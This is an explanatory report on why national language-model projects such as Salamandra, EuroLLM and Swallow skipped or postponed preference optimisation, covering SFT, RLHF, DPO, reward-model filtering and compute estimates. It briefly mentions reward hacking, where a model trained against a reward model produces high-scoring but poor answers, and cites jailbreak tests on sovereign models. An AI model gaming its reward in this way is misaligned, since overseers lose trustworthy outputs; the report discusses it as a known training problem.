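# Why national language-model projects skipped or postponed preference optimisation: the reasons they gave and how those reasons fared

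## Preference optimisation and the chat models of national projects

Preference optimisation is a stage of chatbot training that begins once a language model can already answer requests. Developers gather pairs of answers to the same request, one marked better than the other, and train the model so that the better answer becomes more probable relative to the worse one. The big commercial developers do this routinely. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) reviews the public documentation of six model families from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba, and treats reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the best-known form of preference optimisation, as the standard way to finish such a model.

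A national project develops a language model for a country, a region or a language community. Examples include Salamandra in Spain, Lucie in France and LLM-jp in Japan. Many of these projects skipped preference optimisation, training their models on example answers alone and releasing the results as chat models. Some gave reasons for stopping there, ranging from a shortage of computing power to worry about what further training would do to the language. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced in May 2023, made preference optimisation much simpler. Whether the reasons still held after DPO depends on what preference optimisation requires of a team and which of those requirements DPO removed.

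### From base model to chat model

Every chat model starts as a base model, which has learned only to predict the next piece of text. *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (Lambert, 2026) compares the two kinds of model on the prompt "The president of the United States in 2006 was". The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B gave George W. Bush's name, then continued with the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Tülu 3 405B, a chat model, produced a complete sentence, gave the dates of Bush's two terms and stopped.

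The same thing happens in a smaller language such as Catalan. If someone types *Per què el cel és blau? Explica-ho a un nen de sis anys* ("Why is the sky blue? Explain it to a six-year-old"), a base model may well add a second question, because web pages often list questions one after another.

The usual remedy is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect requests together with good answers and train the model to imitate the answers, token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one). For a request $x$ and an example answer $y$, the quantity that training pushes down is

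$$-\sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $\pi$ stands for the model's probabilities and $y_{<t}$ for the part of the answer before token $t$. The Salamandra team used this recipe. According to the *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), only the words of the answer counted towards the loss, and the 7-billion-parameter model finished in 16 hours.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can work with very little data in the target language. In *Got Compute, but No Data*, Zosa, Komulainen and Pyysalo (2025) fine-tuned the Finnish model Poro 34B on English conversations only, and it answered Finnish requests in Finnish less than half the time. Adding about 400 machine-translated Finnish conversations raised the share to 90 per cent.

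After SFT, the Catalan model might give two different answers to the question about the sky. Answer A is *La llum del sol porta molts colors barrejats. L'aire escampa sobretot el blau, i per això el veiem per tot el cel* ("Sunlight carries many colours mixed together. The air scatters mostly the blue, and so we see it all over the sky"). Answer B is *El color blau es deu a la dispersió de Rayleigh, inversament proporcional a la quarta potència de la longitud d'ona* ("The blue colour is due to Rayleigh scattering, inversely proportional to the fourth power of the wavelength"). Both are grammatical and true, but a six-year-old would not understand B.

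SFT can use only part of that judgement. The developers could add A to their examples, but not the knowledge that B is worse. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human* (2023) says the main limitation of SFT is that it shows a model the best responses without comparing them with weaker ones. Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025), in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, say more cautiously that a model can pick up coherence or safety from SFT if the examples contain enough of it, although the training doesn't target those qualities directly. Preference optimisation does target them, but it needs someone who reads Catalan, or a model standing in for such a person, to judge that A is better than B.

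### Learning from comparisons with a reward model

OpenAI set the pattern for RLHF with InstructGPT, a version of its GPT-3 model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the method, which began with SFT on about 13,000 prompts.

1. They collected comparisons. A team of about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. Nine ranked answers give 36 pairs, and there were 33,000 prompts.
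2. They fitted a reward model. This is a copy of a fine-tuned language model whose last layer has made way for one that puts out a single number, the score of an answer.
3. They let the model in training, which the literature calls the policy, write its own answers to about 31,000 further prompts, and had the reward model score them.
4. They updated the policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that moves the policy towards high-scoring answers in small, bounded steps. Then the policy wrote fresh answers and the cycle began again.

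The link between comparisons and scores in the second step is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the 1950s for ranking things by paired contests. It sets the probability that a judge prefers answer A to answer B at

$$p(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $r$ is the score. Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of one point means a 73 per cent chance. Training adjusts the scores until the choices that the judges made become as probable as possible. Only differences between scores matter, a fact on which DPO later turned.

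A reward model estimates the quality of answers from a limited number of comparisons. A policy trained hard enough to maximise its score can produce answers that score well but read badly, which is known as reward hacking. Ouyang and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty from the reward, and the penalty grew as the policy's probabilities drifted away from those of the SFT model. They measured this drift with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log-ratio between the two sets of probabilities.

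All this takes at least four models at once, as *Efficient RLHF* (2023) sets out:

| Model | What it does | Does training change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Writes the answers and ends up as the chat model | Yes |
| Reference | Frozen copy of the SFT model, the yardstick for drift | No |
| Reward model | Scores each finished answer | No |
| Value model | Estimates the score that an answer will earn | Yes |

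The value model predicts the reward, so that the update can depend on whether an answer did better or worse than expected. In one PPO step, as *HetRL* (2025) describes it, the policy generates answers, the reference model computes its own probabilities for them, the reward and value models score them, and then the policy and value model are updated. Four models of 7 billion parameters, at two bytes per parameter, take up 56 gigabytes of memory, not counting the working space that training needs. *Efficient RLHF* avoided running PPO on all the models' parameters because of its "extreme cost" and trained small add-on matrices instead.

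The results explain why the industry put up with this. Labellers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Among models of equal size, they ranked plain GPT-3 lowest, followed by GPT-3 with a well-made prompt, the SFT model and then the PPO model, so training on comparisons improved the answers beyond what the example answers had achieved. Two details matter for anyone repeating the exercise in Catalan or Finnish: more than 96 per cent of the data was in English, and even these screened and trained labellers agreed with one another only about 73 per cent of the time.

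### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to pursue the same goal with no separate reward model and no sampling during training. They started from the objective that RLHF already had:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the reward for answer $y$ to request $x$, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the frozen SFT model, and $\beta$ sets the price of drifting away from it. This problem has an exact solution. With some algebra the objective becomes a KL divergence between $\pi$ and one particular distribution, plus a term that $\pi$ cannot affect. A KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions coincide, so the best policy is that distribution:

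$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big).$$

The best policy takes the probability that the SFT model gave to each answer and multiplies it by a factor that grows with the reward. $Z(x)$ rescales the results so that they add up to one. To compute $Z(x)$ exactly, one would have to sum over every possible answer to the request, which is hopeless in practice. Rafailov and colleagues got round this by reading the equation backwards and solving it for the reward:

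$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The Bradley–Terry formula needs only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same request. $Z(x)$ is the same for both and cancels. Now put the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in the place of the ideal policy, and write $g(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ for the amount by which an answer's log-probability has risen against the reference. With $y_w$ for the chosen answer and $y_l$ for the rejected one, the loss for one pair is

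$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[g(y_w) - g(y_l)\big]\Big).$$

A program can compute this in a few lines from log-probabilities that any language model provides.

If training raises the log-probability of Catalan answer A by 2 nats relative to the reference and lowers that of answer B by 3, A becomes about seven times as probable as it was and B about a twentieth as probable. (A nat is one unit of natural logarithm.) With $\beta = 0.1$, the margin is $0.1 \times (2 - (-3)) = 0.5$, the modelled preference for A is $\sigma(0.5) = 0.62$, and the loss is $-\log \sigma(0.5) = 0.47$. Before training, the margin was zero, the preference 0.5 and the loss 0.69. The pair's weight in the next update also drops from 0.5 to 0.38, because the update formula gives most weight to pairs that the model still orders wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues report that a version without this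 weighting could make a model degenerate.

The loss depends only on the margin. If A's log-probability had fallen by 1 nat and B's by 6, the margin would again be 0.5 and the loss 0.47, even though A, the answer the judge preferred, would be less probable than before training. In *Lecture 6* of a course on RLHF, Lambert warns of this and illustrates it with a training run of the open model Olmo 1B. The gap between chosen and rejected answers widened in that run, while the probability of the chosen answers could still drift down.

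In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues showed that DPO worked, though their evidence was limited to English and fairly small models. They tested it on film-review sentiment, summaries of Reddit posts and one-turn dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the DPO summaries to human-written references about 61 per cent of the time, against 57 per cent for PPO at its best setting. Human raters who compared the two directly chose DPO 58 per cent of the time. Fine-tuning on the chosen summaries alone hardly improved the SFT model, which suggests that much of DPO's benefit came from contrasting them with the rejected ones.

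Finnish evidence came later and is more modest. Zosa and colleagues applied DPO to Poro after SFT, using a public English preference set and a Finnish machine translation of it. On a test of explicit instructions, such as "use these keywords" or "answer in this format", accuracy rose from 34.5 to 37.8 per cent in Finnish and from 40.0 to 44.7 per cent in English. Because a program checks the answers, the gain shows that the model follows such instructions better, but not whether its Finnish reads well.

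DPO is an offline method, meaning that it trains on a fixed set of answers collected beforehand. PPO is online, because the policy (the model being trained) keeps writing new answers, which are then scored. Answers that the policy wrote are called on-policy. In the original outline of DPO, the SFT model writes both answers and people then judge them, so the data is on-policy at the start. But Rafailov and colleagues expected teams to prefer reusing public preference sets, which mostly contain other models' answers. Lambert thinks that some on-policy answers help, and that offline training has a slightly lower performance ceiling because it can't go beyond what the fixed set covers. He also observes that most DPO now relies on AI feedback, in which a strong language model, rather than a person, picks the better answer.

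Of the other offline methods that followed, three come up often in model documentation. Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) learns from single answers marked good or bad, so it doesn't need paired answers. Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) adds a preference term to the SFT loss and drops the reference model. Simple preference optimisation (SimPO) also drops the reference model. It compares answers by their average log-probability per token, so that length alone gives no advantage, and it trains the model to score the chosen answer above the rejected one by a set margin. Lambert thinks the choice among such methods matters far less than the base model and the data.

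### Where national projects stopped

The models of national projects are usually called "sovereign LLMs". *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found no accepted definition of the term in academic papers, policy reports, industry memos or interviews, so it uses three working criteria: the developers are mainly domestic, usually with ties to a national AI agenda or public money; the training data reflects the country's language and culture; and the model is presented as a national alternative to the dominant English-centred ones. These criteria admit large companies, and the paper includes models from Mistral and Alibaba. Firms of that size can afford RLHF, so their choices do little to explain why a small public team went without it.

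A more central example is the project described in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026), in which a consortium trained a model with money from Germany's economics ministry. A national project can also adapt an existing model. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) counts models "developed or adapted under national oversight", and Jupiter-N itself adds Welsh to an open model that lacked it. *Typhoon-S* (Pipatanakul and Taveekitworachai, 2026), from a Thai project, defines the setting as one in which developers must keep control of weights, data and methods with little computing power and few experts. Scarcity is part of that definition, so it is unsurprising that projects so often give it as a reason for leaving a stage out.

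Salamandra's instruct models of early 2025 were trained with ordinary SFT. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026) presented a model for all 24 official languages of the European Union and 11 others, and the only training stage it describes after pretraining is SFT on 10.6 million examples. For some of the data, several open models answered each request, a reward model picked the best answer, and EuroLLM was trained on that answer alone. A model trained only with SFT can therefore still learn something about preferences from its data.

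Other language projects did use preference optimisation. *ChocoLlama* (2024), a Dutch effort, ran DPO after SFT on four GPUs, using a Dutch version of an existing English preference set. Typhoon-S's developers skipped it to avoid what they call complex preference tuning pipelines, but they still went beyond SFT. They used on-policy distillation, in which a stronger model corrects the Thai model's own answers token by token.

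How to judge each of these cases depends on when the model was released. Lambert recalls that when the DPO paper appeared in May 2023, most open models described as "aligned" had only had SFT, and that it took until about the autumn for people to find data and settings that made DPO work. Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2, both open chat models, then demonstrated how to use it, and by 2024 DPO dominated open releases. A national project that published an SFT-only chat model in the spring of 2023 was doing what nearly everyone did and hardly needed a reason, while one that did so in 2025 was departing from common practice. Even then, a team could argue that DPO would have added little at the highest level of performance, since Lambert himself regards it as a way to build a solid model but not the best one.

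The omission may also affect safety. Chalkidis found that commercial developers use the preference stage to make models harmless and truthful as well as helpful. Chae and colleagues ran jailbreaking tests, which try to get around a model's restrictions, and concluded that sovereign models often fail to meet even basic safety standards. They did not test whether a missing preference stage caused this, and their sample includes commercial models, so the connection is plausible but unproven.

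Projects gave five kinds of reason for stopping at SFT: limited computing power, too few native speakers to judge answers, the licences on existing preference data, fear of harming the language, and the model's status as a research preview. DPO should have weakened the argument from computing power most, because it removed the reward model, the value model and the cycle of generating and scoring answers. It still needs preference pairs, so somebody or something must still judge answers in Catalan or Finnish, and the pairs still come with a licence. DPO may even have strengthened the worry about language, because a team that downloads its pairs trains on text that other models wrote or a machine translated. A model's status as a research preview is not a technical obstacle, so a better algorithm could not remove it. Did the projects still hold to their reasons after DPO appeared, or did they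 go back and add the missing stage?

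## What counts as a stated reason

The first step in judging whether a project's reason held up is to check that the project gave one. Technical reports and model cards (the information pages that accompany a downloadable model) contain similar-looking statements that support quite different conclusions. The table separates five cases and illustrates each with made-up wording.

| What the project published | Made-up example | What a reader can infer |
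|---|---|---|
| A reason | "We left out DPO because we had no Catalan-speaking judges." | The stage did not take place, and the team thought this explanation worth printing |
| A deferral | "Preference tuning will follow in the next version." | The stage did not take place, and the team meant to add it |
| A bare disclosure | "This model is not aligned with human preferences." | The stage did not take place |
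| Nothing | None | Neither whether the stage took place nor why |
| An explanation after criticism | "It was only a prototype, so we had not trained it on preferences." | How the team defended the release once it had to |

Pipatanakul and Taveekitworachai gave a reason when they wrote that they wanted to spare Thai developers complex preference tuning pipelines. Readers can check that reason, for instance by finding out how complex the pipelines still were at the time. A deferral, in which a team promises to add preference optimisation later, gives them less to check, because only later releases can show whether the team meant it. But a team that makes this promise probably doesn't believe that preference optimisation would harm its language.

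A disclosure that gives no reason is compatible with any reason, and readers easily assume one, usually a small budget. The developers of Salamandra and of the Japanese model Swallow both published disclaimers close to this type.

A developer's silence about preference optimisation is weaker evidence still. Chalkidis left the French company Mistral out of a survey of alignment practices because its documents hardly discuss the subject. Yet one sentence in a Mistral paper reports that the company trained its Mixtral chat model with DPO on paired feedback. Without that sentence, a reader who treated silence as omission would have wrongly concluded that Mistral skipped the stage. Chalkidis also found that developers sometimes bury such details in the appendices of hundred-page documents. Silence is stronger evidence when a team has published its whole training recipe, because a complete recipe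 would include the stage if the team had used it.

The developers of the French model Lucie explained themselves in January 2025, after users had mocked the chatbot's mistakes. A team responding to criticism has a motive to make excuses, so its explanation is much more credible if the same point appears in a document from before the criticism. The explanation may still be true without one, and it may be more detailed than anything in a technical report, because journalists ask questions.

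### Printed reasons and operative reasons

Even a reason that a team published early and sincerely may not have decided anything. Suppose a team has no Catalan-speaking judges and must deliver its model before a grant runs out in June. The team truthfully cites the lack of judges, but the deadline would have stopped the work even if ten judges had turned up in May. The operative reason is the one whose removal would have changed the decision. Readers can seldom identify it directly from a technical report, but they can look for cases where the obstacle disappeared or where the same people did preference optimisation elsewhere.

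EuroLLM, an EU-funded collaboration of universities and companies, warns on the card for its 22-billion-parameter chat model that the model "has not been aligned to human preferences", so it may produce hallucinations, harmful content or false statements. This warning gives users a reason to be careful but doesn't explain why the project left out preference optimisation.

The sentence also looks like boilerplate. The EuroLLM team used it on the card for the 9B base model and then, word for word, on the card for the 22B base model, where it is trivially true because that model had no post-training. It also appears in a copy of the card for the 9B chat model, NVIDIA's *eurollm-9b-instruct*. When the team updated its 9B models, it kept the sentence on the chat model's card and, almost unchanged, on the base model's. The warning can still be true when copied. The updated 9B chat card includes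 the full training configuration, which contains SFT and nothing after it. But a sentence reused for base and chat models, in two sizes and over two rounds of releases, is poor evidence that anyone reconsidered the matter each time. A copied reason would have the same weakness, and could still be repeated after it had stopped being true.

The technical reports add no reason. Martins, Alves and colleagues (2025), in *EuroLLM-9B*, describe three passes of SFT over 1.95 million examples and then go straight to the evaluation. *EuroLLM-22B* describes five passes over its larger dataset and also goes straight to the evaluation, and neither its conclusions nor its appendices return to the subject.

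The EuroLLM team did not say it was postponing preference optimisation, either. Martins and colleagues described larger models as future work. In the December 2025 launch post for *EuroLLM-22B*, the team promised a technical report, extra checkpoints and, again, larger models. The University of Edinburgh, a project partner, named speech, vision and video as the next step in *Europe takes another step toward AI sovereignty with the launch of EuroLLM-22B*, with a grant of 2 million GPU-hours on the Jupiter supercomputer from 2026. EuroLLM therefore belongs with the bare disclosures.

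Lack of expertise in preference optimisation may explain its absence from some small public projects, but it does not fit EuroLLM. *Tower+* (Rei, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025), which appeared in the same month as the 9B report, presented models for translation and general chat. Their recipe put preference optimisation after SFT, followed by reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check. Six of the seven people who wrote *Tower+* also signed both EuroLLM reports, and the 22B team took part of its data recipe from *Tower+*. Those six people may have lacked time, or the project's grants may not have paid for this kind of work or may have set a date that left no room for it. The Edinburgh announcement makes such an explanation plausible, because it shows that the partners had other priorities for their next large allocation of computing time, but nothing in the reports or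 cards confirms it.

### Preference information without a preference stage

The EuroLLM model card that contains the warning also says that the team used a reward model to select the best answers for training. Reward models are trained on human or machine preferences, so preferences did influence the 22B chat model indirectly. Preferences can reach a model in three such indirect ways, and a project can use all three without running a preference optimisation stage.

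One path is selection, which the EuroLLM-22B team used. The candidate answers came from open models of the DeepSeek, Qwen, Tülu and Llama families, and the reward model Skywork-Gemma2-27B chose among them. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, trained the Skywork reward models on 80,000 preference pairs picked from open datasets. The judgements in those pairs therefore influenced which answers EuroLLM learned to imitate.

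If three models answer the earlier Catalan question about the blue sky and their answers score 2.1, 0.7 and −0.4, only the first answer goes into the training set. SFT then runs on it as usual. Neither the scores nor the other two answers enter the loss, so the model being trained gets no information that this answer scored higher than others, or by how much.

The reward model selected only part of the data. The team also added ready-made records from other collections, including two million on science, technology and mathematics. With the new recipe, accuracy on a test of explicit instructions rose from 46.3 to 62.4 per cent for the 9B model and from 61.6 to 67.2 per cent for the 22B model. The effect of the selection is hard to isolate because the new recipe also brought in more data sources and stronger models to write the answers. The evaluation covers instructions, knowledge, science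 and translation, but not safety or which answers people prefer.

For the earlier 9B model, Martins and colleagues used a reward model, ArmoRM, more sparingly. They removed answers that scored below 0.08, unless the score was low because the request was hard to read. This filter removes the worst answers but doesn't choose among the rest. They concede that such scores are uncalibrated and describe the threshold as a compromise between quality and the amount of data left. They also tested ArmoRM on other languages and found a correlation above 0.7 between its scores for English examples and for translations of them, which suggests that it scores a translation roughly as it scores the original. The correlation can't show whether a Finn would agree with the scores, or would notice translationese (the unnatural wording typical of translated text) that ArmoRM failed to detect.

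A project can also inherit preference optimisation from the model it starts with. National projects often start from someone else's model, usually a base model, but *Llama 3.1 Swallow* (2024) describes an exception. For version 0.2 of its 8B chat model, the Swallow team, from the Tokyo Institute of Technology and the research institute AIST, started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model that Meta had already trained on preferences. The team continued pretraining it on largely Japanese text and then applied SFT.

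It is unclear how much of Meta's preference training survived this. On an English programming test, Meta's chat model solved 63 per cent of the problems and Swallow v0.2 only 47 per cent, so some of what Meta had put in was evidently lost. In Japanese conversation, with GPT-4 as judge, Swallow v0.2 scored 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.47 for Meta's model. Neither figure measures whether the model kept Meta's habits of refusing, hedging or being polite. The team's disclaimer, that it had not tuned its models to follow human intent and safety considerations, describes its own work correctly. But Meta had already put the model through preference optimisation, so it is safest to say only that the project skipped the stage.

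Imitation is by far the most common path. If a preference-tuned model writes the example answers, a student trained on them by SFT picks up some of the results of that tuning, such as the usual length of an answer, its tone and the requests it declines. Swallow's Japanese data came from two such models, Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Google's Gemma 2 27B. EuroLLM-22B learned from chat models too. The student indirectly acquires the preferences of Meta's or Google's annotators, but only for the kinds of request in the dataset. So many projects now train on synthetic answers that if imitation counted as preference optimisation, hardly any project would have skipped the stage.

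Swallow v0.2 combines all three paths. The Swallow team started from a chat model, imitated other models, and used AI feedback. For each request in one Japanese dataset, the 405B Llama model wrote six answers and a 70B Llama model selected among them. The team left this selection out for the English counterpart, so the AI feedback went into the Japanese half, where native judges would have been most useful.

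### Does filtering with a reward model count?

If preference optimisation means any training that makes preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones, selecting among candidate answers comes close to it. Whether it counts depends on who wrote the candidates.

Suppose the model in training writes $n$ answers to a request itself, a reward model picks the best one, and SFT trains the model to imitate the winner. Leaving ties aside, the winners follow the distribution

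$$\pi_{\text{best}}(y \mid x) = n\,F(y)^{\,n-1}\,\pi(y \mid x),$$

where $F(y)$ is the share of the model's own answers that score lower than $y$. With six candidates, an answer that beats nearly all others becomes about six times as probable as it was. A middling answer, with $F = 0.5$, drops to $6 \times 0.5^5 \approx 0.19$, or about a fifth of its former probability. A model that learns to imitate the winners moves towards this distribution. Preferred answers gain on rejected ones, which satisfies the definition, even though the loss is the ordinary one from SFT. Developers know the procedure as rejection sampling, and it can stand in for PPO.

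For EuroLLM-22B, other models generated the candidate answers. Selecting among them made the training data better than those models' average output, but the selection did not depend on what EuroLLM tended to generate. If the base model tended to give the answer about Rayleigh scattering, nobody sampled that answer, scored it or trained the model away from it. SFT could make that answer more probable where it shared phrases with the selected one. Some evidence suggests that the difference matters in practice: when Rafailov and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the chosen summaries alone, they gained almost nothing over plain SFT. That result may not fully carry over, because it came from one English task and the chosen summaries had not been selected from the outputs of several strong models. By the definition, EuroLLM-22B skipped preference optimisation, although it made considerable use of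 preferences in selecting its training data.

This report does not count filtering SFT data as preference optimisation. The reasons projects gave concern a training stage they did not run, with its costs and its need for pairs, and we can test those reasons only if filtering doesn't count as running that stage. The objection that this distinction is too fine has some merit. A student trained only on winning answers does favour better answers more than the models that wrote the candidates, and a user who likes the result will not care whether rejected answers entered the loss.

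The filter undermines some of the reasons a team might give. A team that has scored several answers to each request already has preference pairs, because the best answer can be paired with any of the worse ones. The EuroLLM-22B team could have used such pairs for DPO without hiring any judges. The results might have been disappointing, since the pairs would have consisted of other models' answers and the reward model may not judge Maltese or Irish well. Still, a lack of comparisons is an unlikely explanation for what EuroLLM did. The project's reports and cards give no explanation, so its models can't be counted as evidence for the argument from computing power or for any of the other four.

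## The compute budget

The argument from computing power runs as follows:

1. Preference optimisation keeps several models in memory and constantly generates new answers, so it takes a lot of computing time.
2. National projects live on fixed allocations of supercomputer time.
3. Pretraining has first claim on the allocation, because a project without a base model has nothing to fine-tune.
4. Too little computing time therefore remains for preference optimisation.

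It is hard to find a project that published this argument in full. *GPT-SW3* (2023), a Swedish report on models for the Nordic languages, comes closest. It describes SFT as the final training step for the chat models and calls the developers' efforts "constrained by limited funding and compute resources". But that sentence refers to the whole project and doesn't mention preference optimisation.

Teams that do discuss preference optimisation mostly point to labour or data as the obstacle. Pipatanakul and Taveekitworachai worry that the "engineering complexity and data requirements" of full post-training pipelines are too much for small teams. The Basque study *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) left out preference training, although its team had already collected preference data. It attributes its limited scope to the work each further comparison would have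 added, including expensive human evaluations. Simplício, Vinagre and colleagues (2026) complain in *AMALIA Technical Report* of limited computing resources for pretraining their European Portuguese model, but they still ran DPO.

The *Salamandra Technical Report* describes limits on computing power that could have explained the lack of preference optimisation, but it does not cite them as the reason. Other users shared the machine, every new job had to queue, and the 7B model's pretraining sometimes ran on 256 GPUs instead of 512. A 40B model was still in training and needed an estimated 215 days. These details support the premises about fixed allocations and the priority of pretraining. The report says that preference optimisation would "undoubtedly improve the overall performance" and that work on it was under way.

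### What RLHF demanded

Before DPO, projects were largely right that preference optimisation took a lot of computing resources. *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem* (2024) calls RLHF computationally demanding because it constantly generates and scores text, and PPO also needed a lot of memory to hold its four models. In a common set-up, each trained parameter takes 16 bytes (two for the weight, two for its gradient and twelve for the optimiser's state) and each frozen parameter takes two. With models of 7 billion parameters, PPO therefore needs 112 gigabytes each for the policy and value models, which are trained, and 14 each for the reference and reward models, which are frozen, or 252 in total.

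The machine that trained Salamandra has four 64-gigabyte H100 GPUs per node. PPO would have nearly filled a node's 256 gigabytes before the policy generated any text. DPO needs 126 gigabytes, about half a node, plus working space. Because DPO's answers are fixed in advance, a team can also compute the reference model's probabilities once, store them and remove that model from memory. After that, DPO holds no more parameters in memory than SFT does.

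But even RLHF took little compute compared with pretraining a large model from scratch. Ouyang and colleagues reported that their 175B model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days for SFT and 60 for PPO, while pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640. (One petaflop/s-day is $10^{15}$ operations per second for a day.) PPO used twelve times as much compute as SFT, but only 1.6 per cent as much as pretraining. A project with enough compute to pretrain a model could have set aside that share if it had planned to.

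The Swedish developers published their report in May 2023, the same month as the DPO paper. They would have had to set up the four-model procedure themselves, so a lack of resources would have been a fair reason at the time. Rafailov and colleagues described DPO as "computationally lightweight", and simple arithmetic supports that description.

### A worked estimate

Suppose a team wants to run DPO on a 7B model with 50,000 preference pairs, and each answer, together with its request, is 500 tokens long. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, and learning from it takes another four. The model in training therefore needs six operations per parameter and token, and the frozen reference model needs two. The total is

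$$50{,}000 \times 2 \times 500 \times 8 \times (7 \times 10^9) = 2.8 \times 10^{18} \text{ operations.}$$

An H100 can perform roughly $10^{15}$ operations per second in the usual 16-bit format. At 40 per cent of that speed, the job takes 7,000 seconds, or just under two hours. In practice the team would spread the work over several GPUs to get enough memory, but the total would still be about two GPU-hours.

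Making the pairs costs more. Suppose that the team's own model writes 32 candidate answers to each of 50,000 requests, and that a reward model of the same size scores them all. The best and worst candidates then form a pair. The two models each process

$$50{,}000 \times 32 \times 500 = 8 \times 10^8 \text{ tokens}$$

at two operations per parameter, which adds up to $2.2 \times 10^{19}$ operations, eight times as many as the training itself. The difference in time is larger still, because a model writes its answers one token at a time and the GPU spends much of that time fetching weights from memory. If writing runs at 10 per cent of peak speed and scoring at 40 per cent, writing takes 31 hours and scoring 8.

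| Step | Operations | Hours on one H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Write 1.6 million candidates | $1.1 \times 10^{19}$ | 31 |
| Score them | $1.1 \times 10^{19}$ | 8 |
| Train with DPO | $2.8 \times 10^{18}$ | 2 |
| Total | $2.5 \times 10^{19}$ | 41 |

The whole procedure would take 41 GPU-hours, or about ten hours on one of Salamandra's four-GPU nodes. A team that downloads its preference pairs needs GPU time only for the last step.

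### What projects reported

These figures assume everything works well and the answers are short. Four projects provide a check on them. The Salamandra team ran SFT for its 7B model on 32 H100s for 16 hours. Simplício and colleagues used 64 H100s for 76 hours of SFT and 12 hours of DPO. *Fietje* (Vanroy, 2024) describes a small Dutch model trained on hardware from the Flemish Supercomputer Center. Its SFT took about a day on 16 A100s, an older type of GPU, and its DPO took about nine hours on one. *CantoneseLLM v2* (Cheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) lists the cost of every stage for a pair of Cantonese models.

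| Model | Source | SFT, GPU-hours | DPO, GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salamandra 7B | *Salamandra Technical Report* | 512 | No DPO |
| AMALIA 9B | Simplício and colleagues | 4,864 | 768 |
| Fietje 2.7B | Vanroy | About 384 | About 9 |
| CantoneseLLM v2 8B | Cheng and colleagues | 47 | 14 |
| CantoneseLLM v2 30B | Cheng and colleagues | 107 | 115 |

DPO used much less compute than SFT in three of the four cases that had both, and slightly more in the other. But the runs took far longer than the formula predicts. For AMALIA's 478,000 pairs it gives about 24 H100-hours, a thirtieth of what the team reported. For Fietje's 18,653 pairs it gives a little under one A100-hour, a tenth of the actual time. *Reducing Detail Hallucinations in Long-Context Regulatory Understanding via Targeted Preference Optimization* (2026) reports 18 hours on four A100s for a 7B model and only 10,000 pairs, nearly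 sixty times the estimate. That project trained on long regulatory documents, so the assumed 500 tokens is much too short. Longer texts probably explain part of the gap in the other cases too, along with padding, repeated passes over the data and the time GPUs spend waiting for one another.

If the estimate of 41 hours is thirty times too low, the true figure is about 1,200 H100-hours, more than twice what Salamandra's SFT used. But pretraining the 7B model took 49 days on up to 512 GPUs, or between 300,000 and 600,000 GPU-hours, depending on how often the team had only 256. Even 1,200 hours is at most 0.4 per cent of that, and the original 41 hours equal about five minutes of pretraining on all 512 GPUs.

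AMALIA can be compared directly with Salamandra because its developers used computing time from the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, which built Salamandra. They started from an intermediate version of EuroLLM-9B and redid only the last phase of pretraining, for 80 hours on 256 H100s. DPO took 3 per cent of the GPU-hours they list for the three stages. They also tried having their own model write 32 candidates for each of 200,000 requests, which by the estimate above adds about 200 hours. So a project that used much less compute for pretraining still had enough for a preference stage at the same centre. But AMALIA appeared a year after the Salamandra report, so the comparison does not show how much computing time the Salamandra team could have had in early 2025.

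### Early Dutch and German runs

By early 2024, teams far smaller than Salamandra's were using DPO. In *Phoenix*, Uhlig, Schacht and Kamath Barkur (2024) describe one of the first German models trained with it. They worked at a university of applied sciences in Ansbach, Bavaria, and published in January, eight months after the DPO paper. They started from a version of Mistral's 7B model that the non-profit LAION had trained further on German text.

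Uhlig and colleagues followed the recipe of the English chat model Zephyr. After SFT, they ran DPO on eight A100s for 941 steps of 64 pairs, about 60,000 pairs. They made one pass through the data instead of Zephyr's three, because the extra passes had barely improved Zephyr's scores. They don't report the running time. The formula gives under an hour, or about nine hours if the run exceeded the estimate by as much as Fietje's did.

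Translation could have cost much more than training. Zephyr's English conversations and preference pairs came to over 1.5 billion characters, which a commercial service would have charged more than 30,000 euros to translate. Uhlig and colleagues instead ran an open translation model on one of the university's own GPUs and estimated the cost at about 30 euros, or 300 with a rented GPU.

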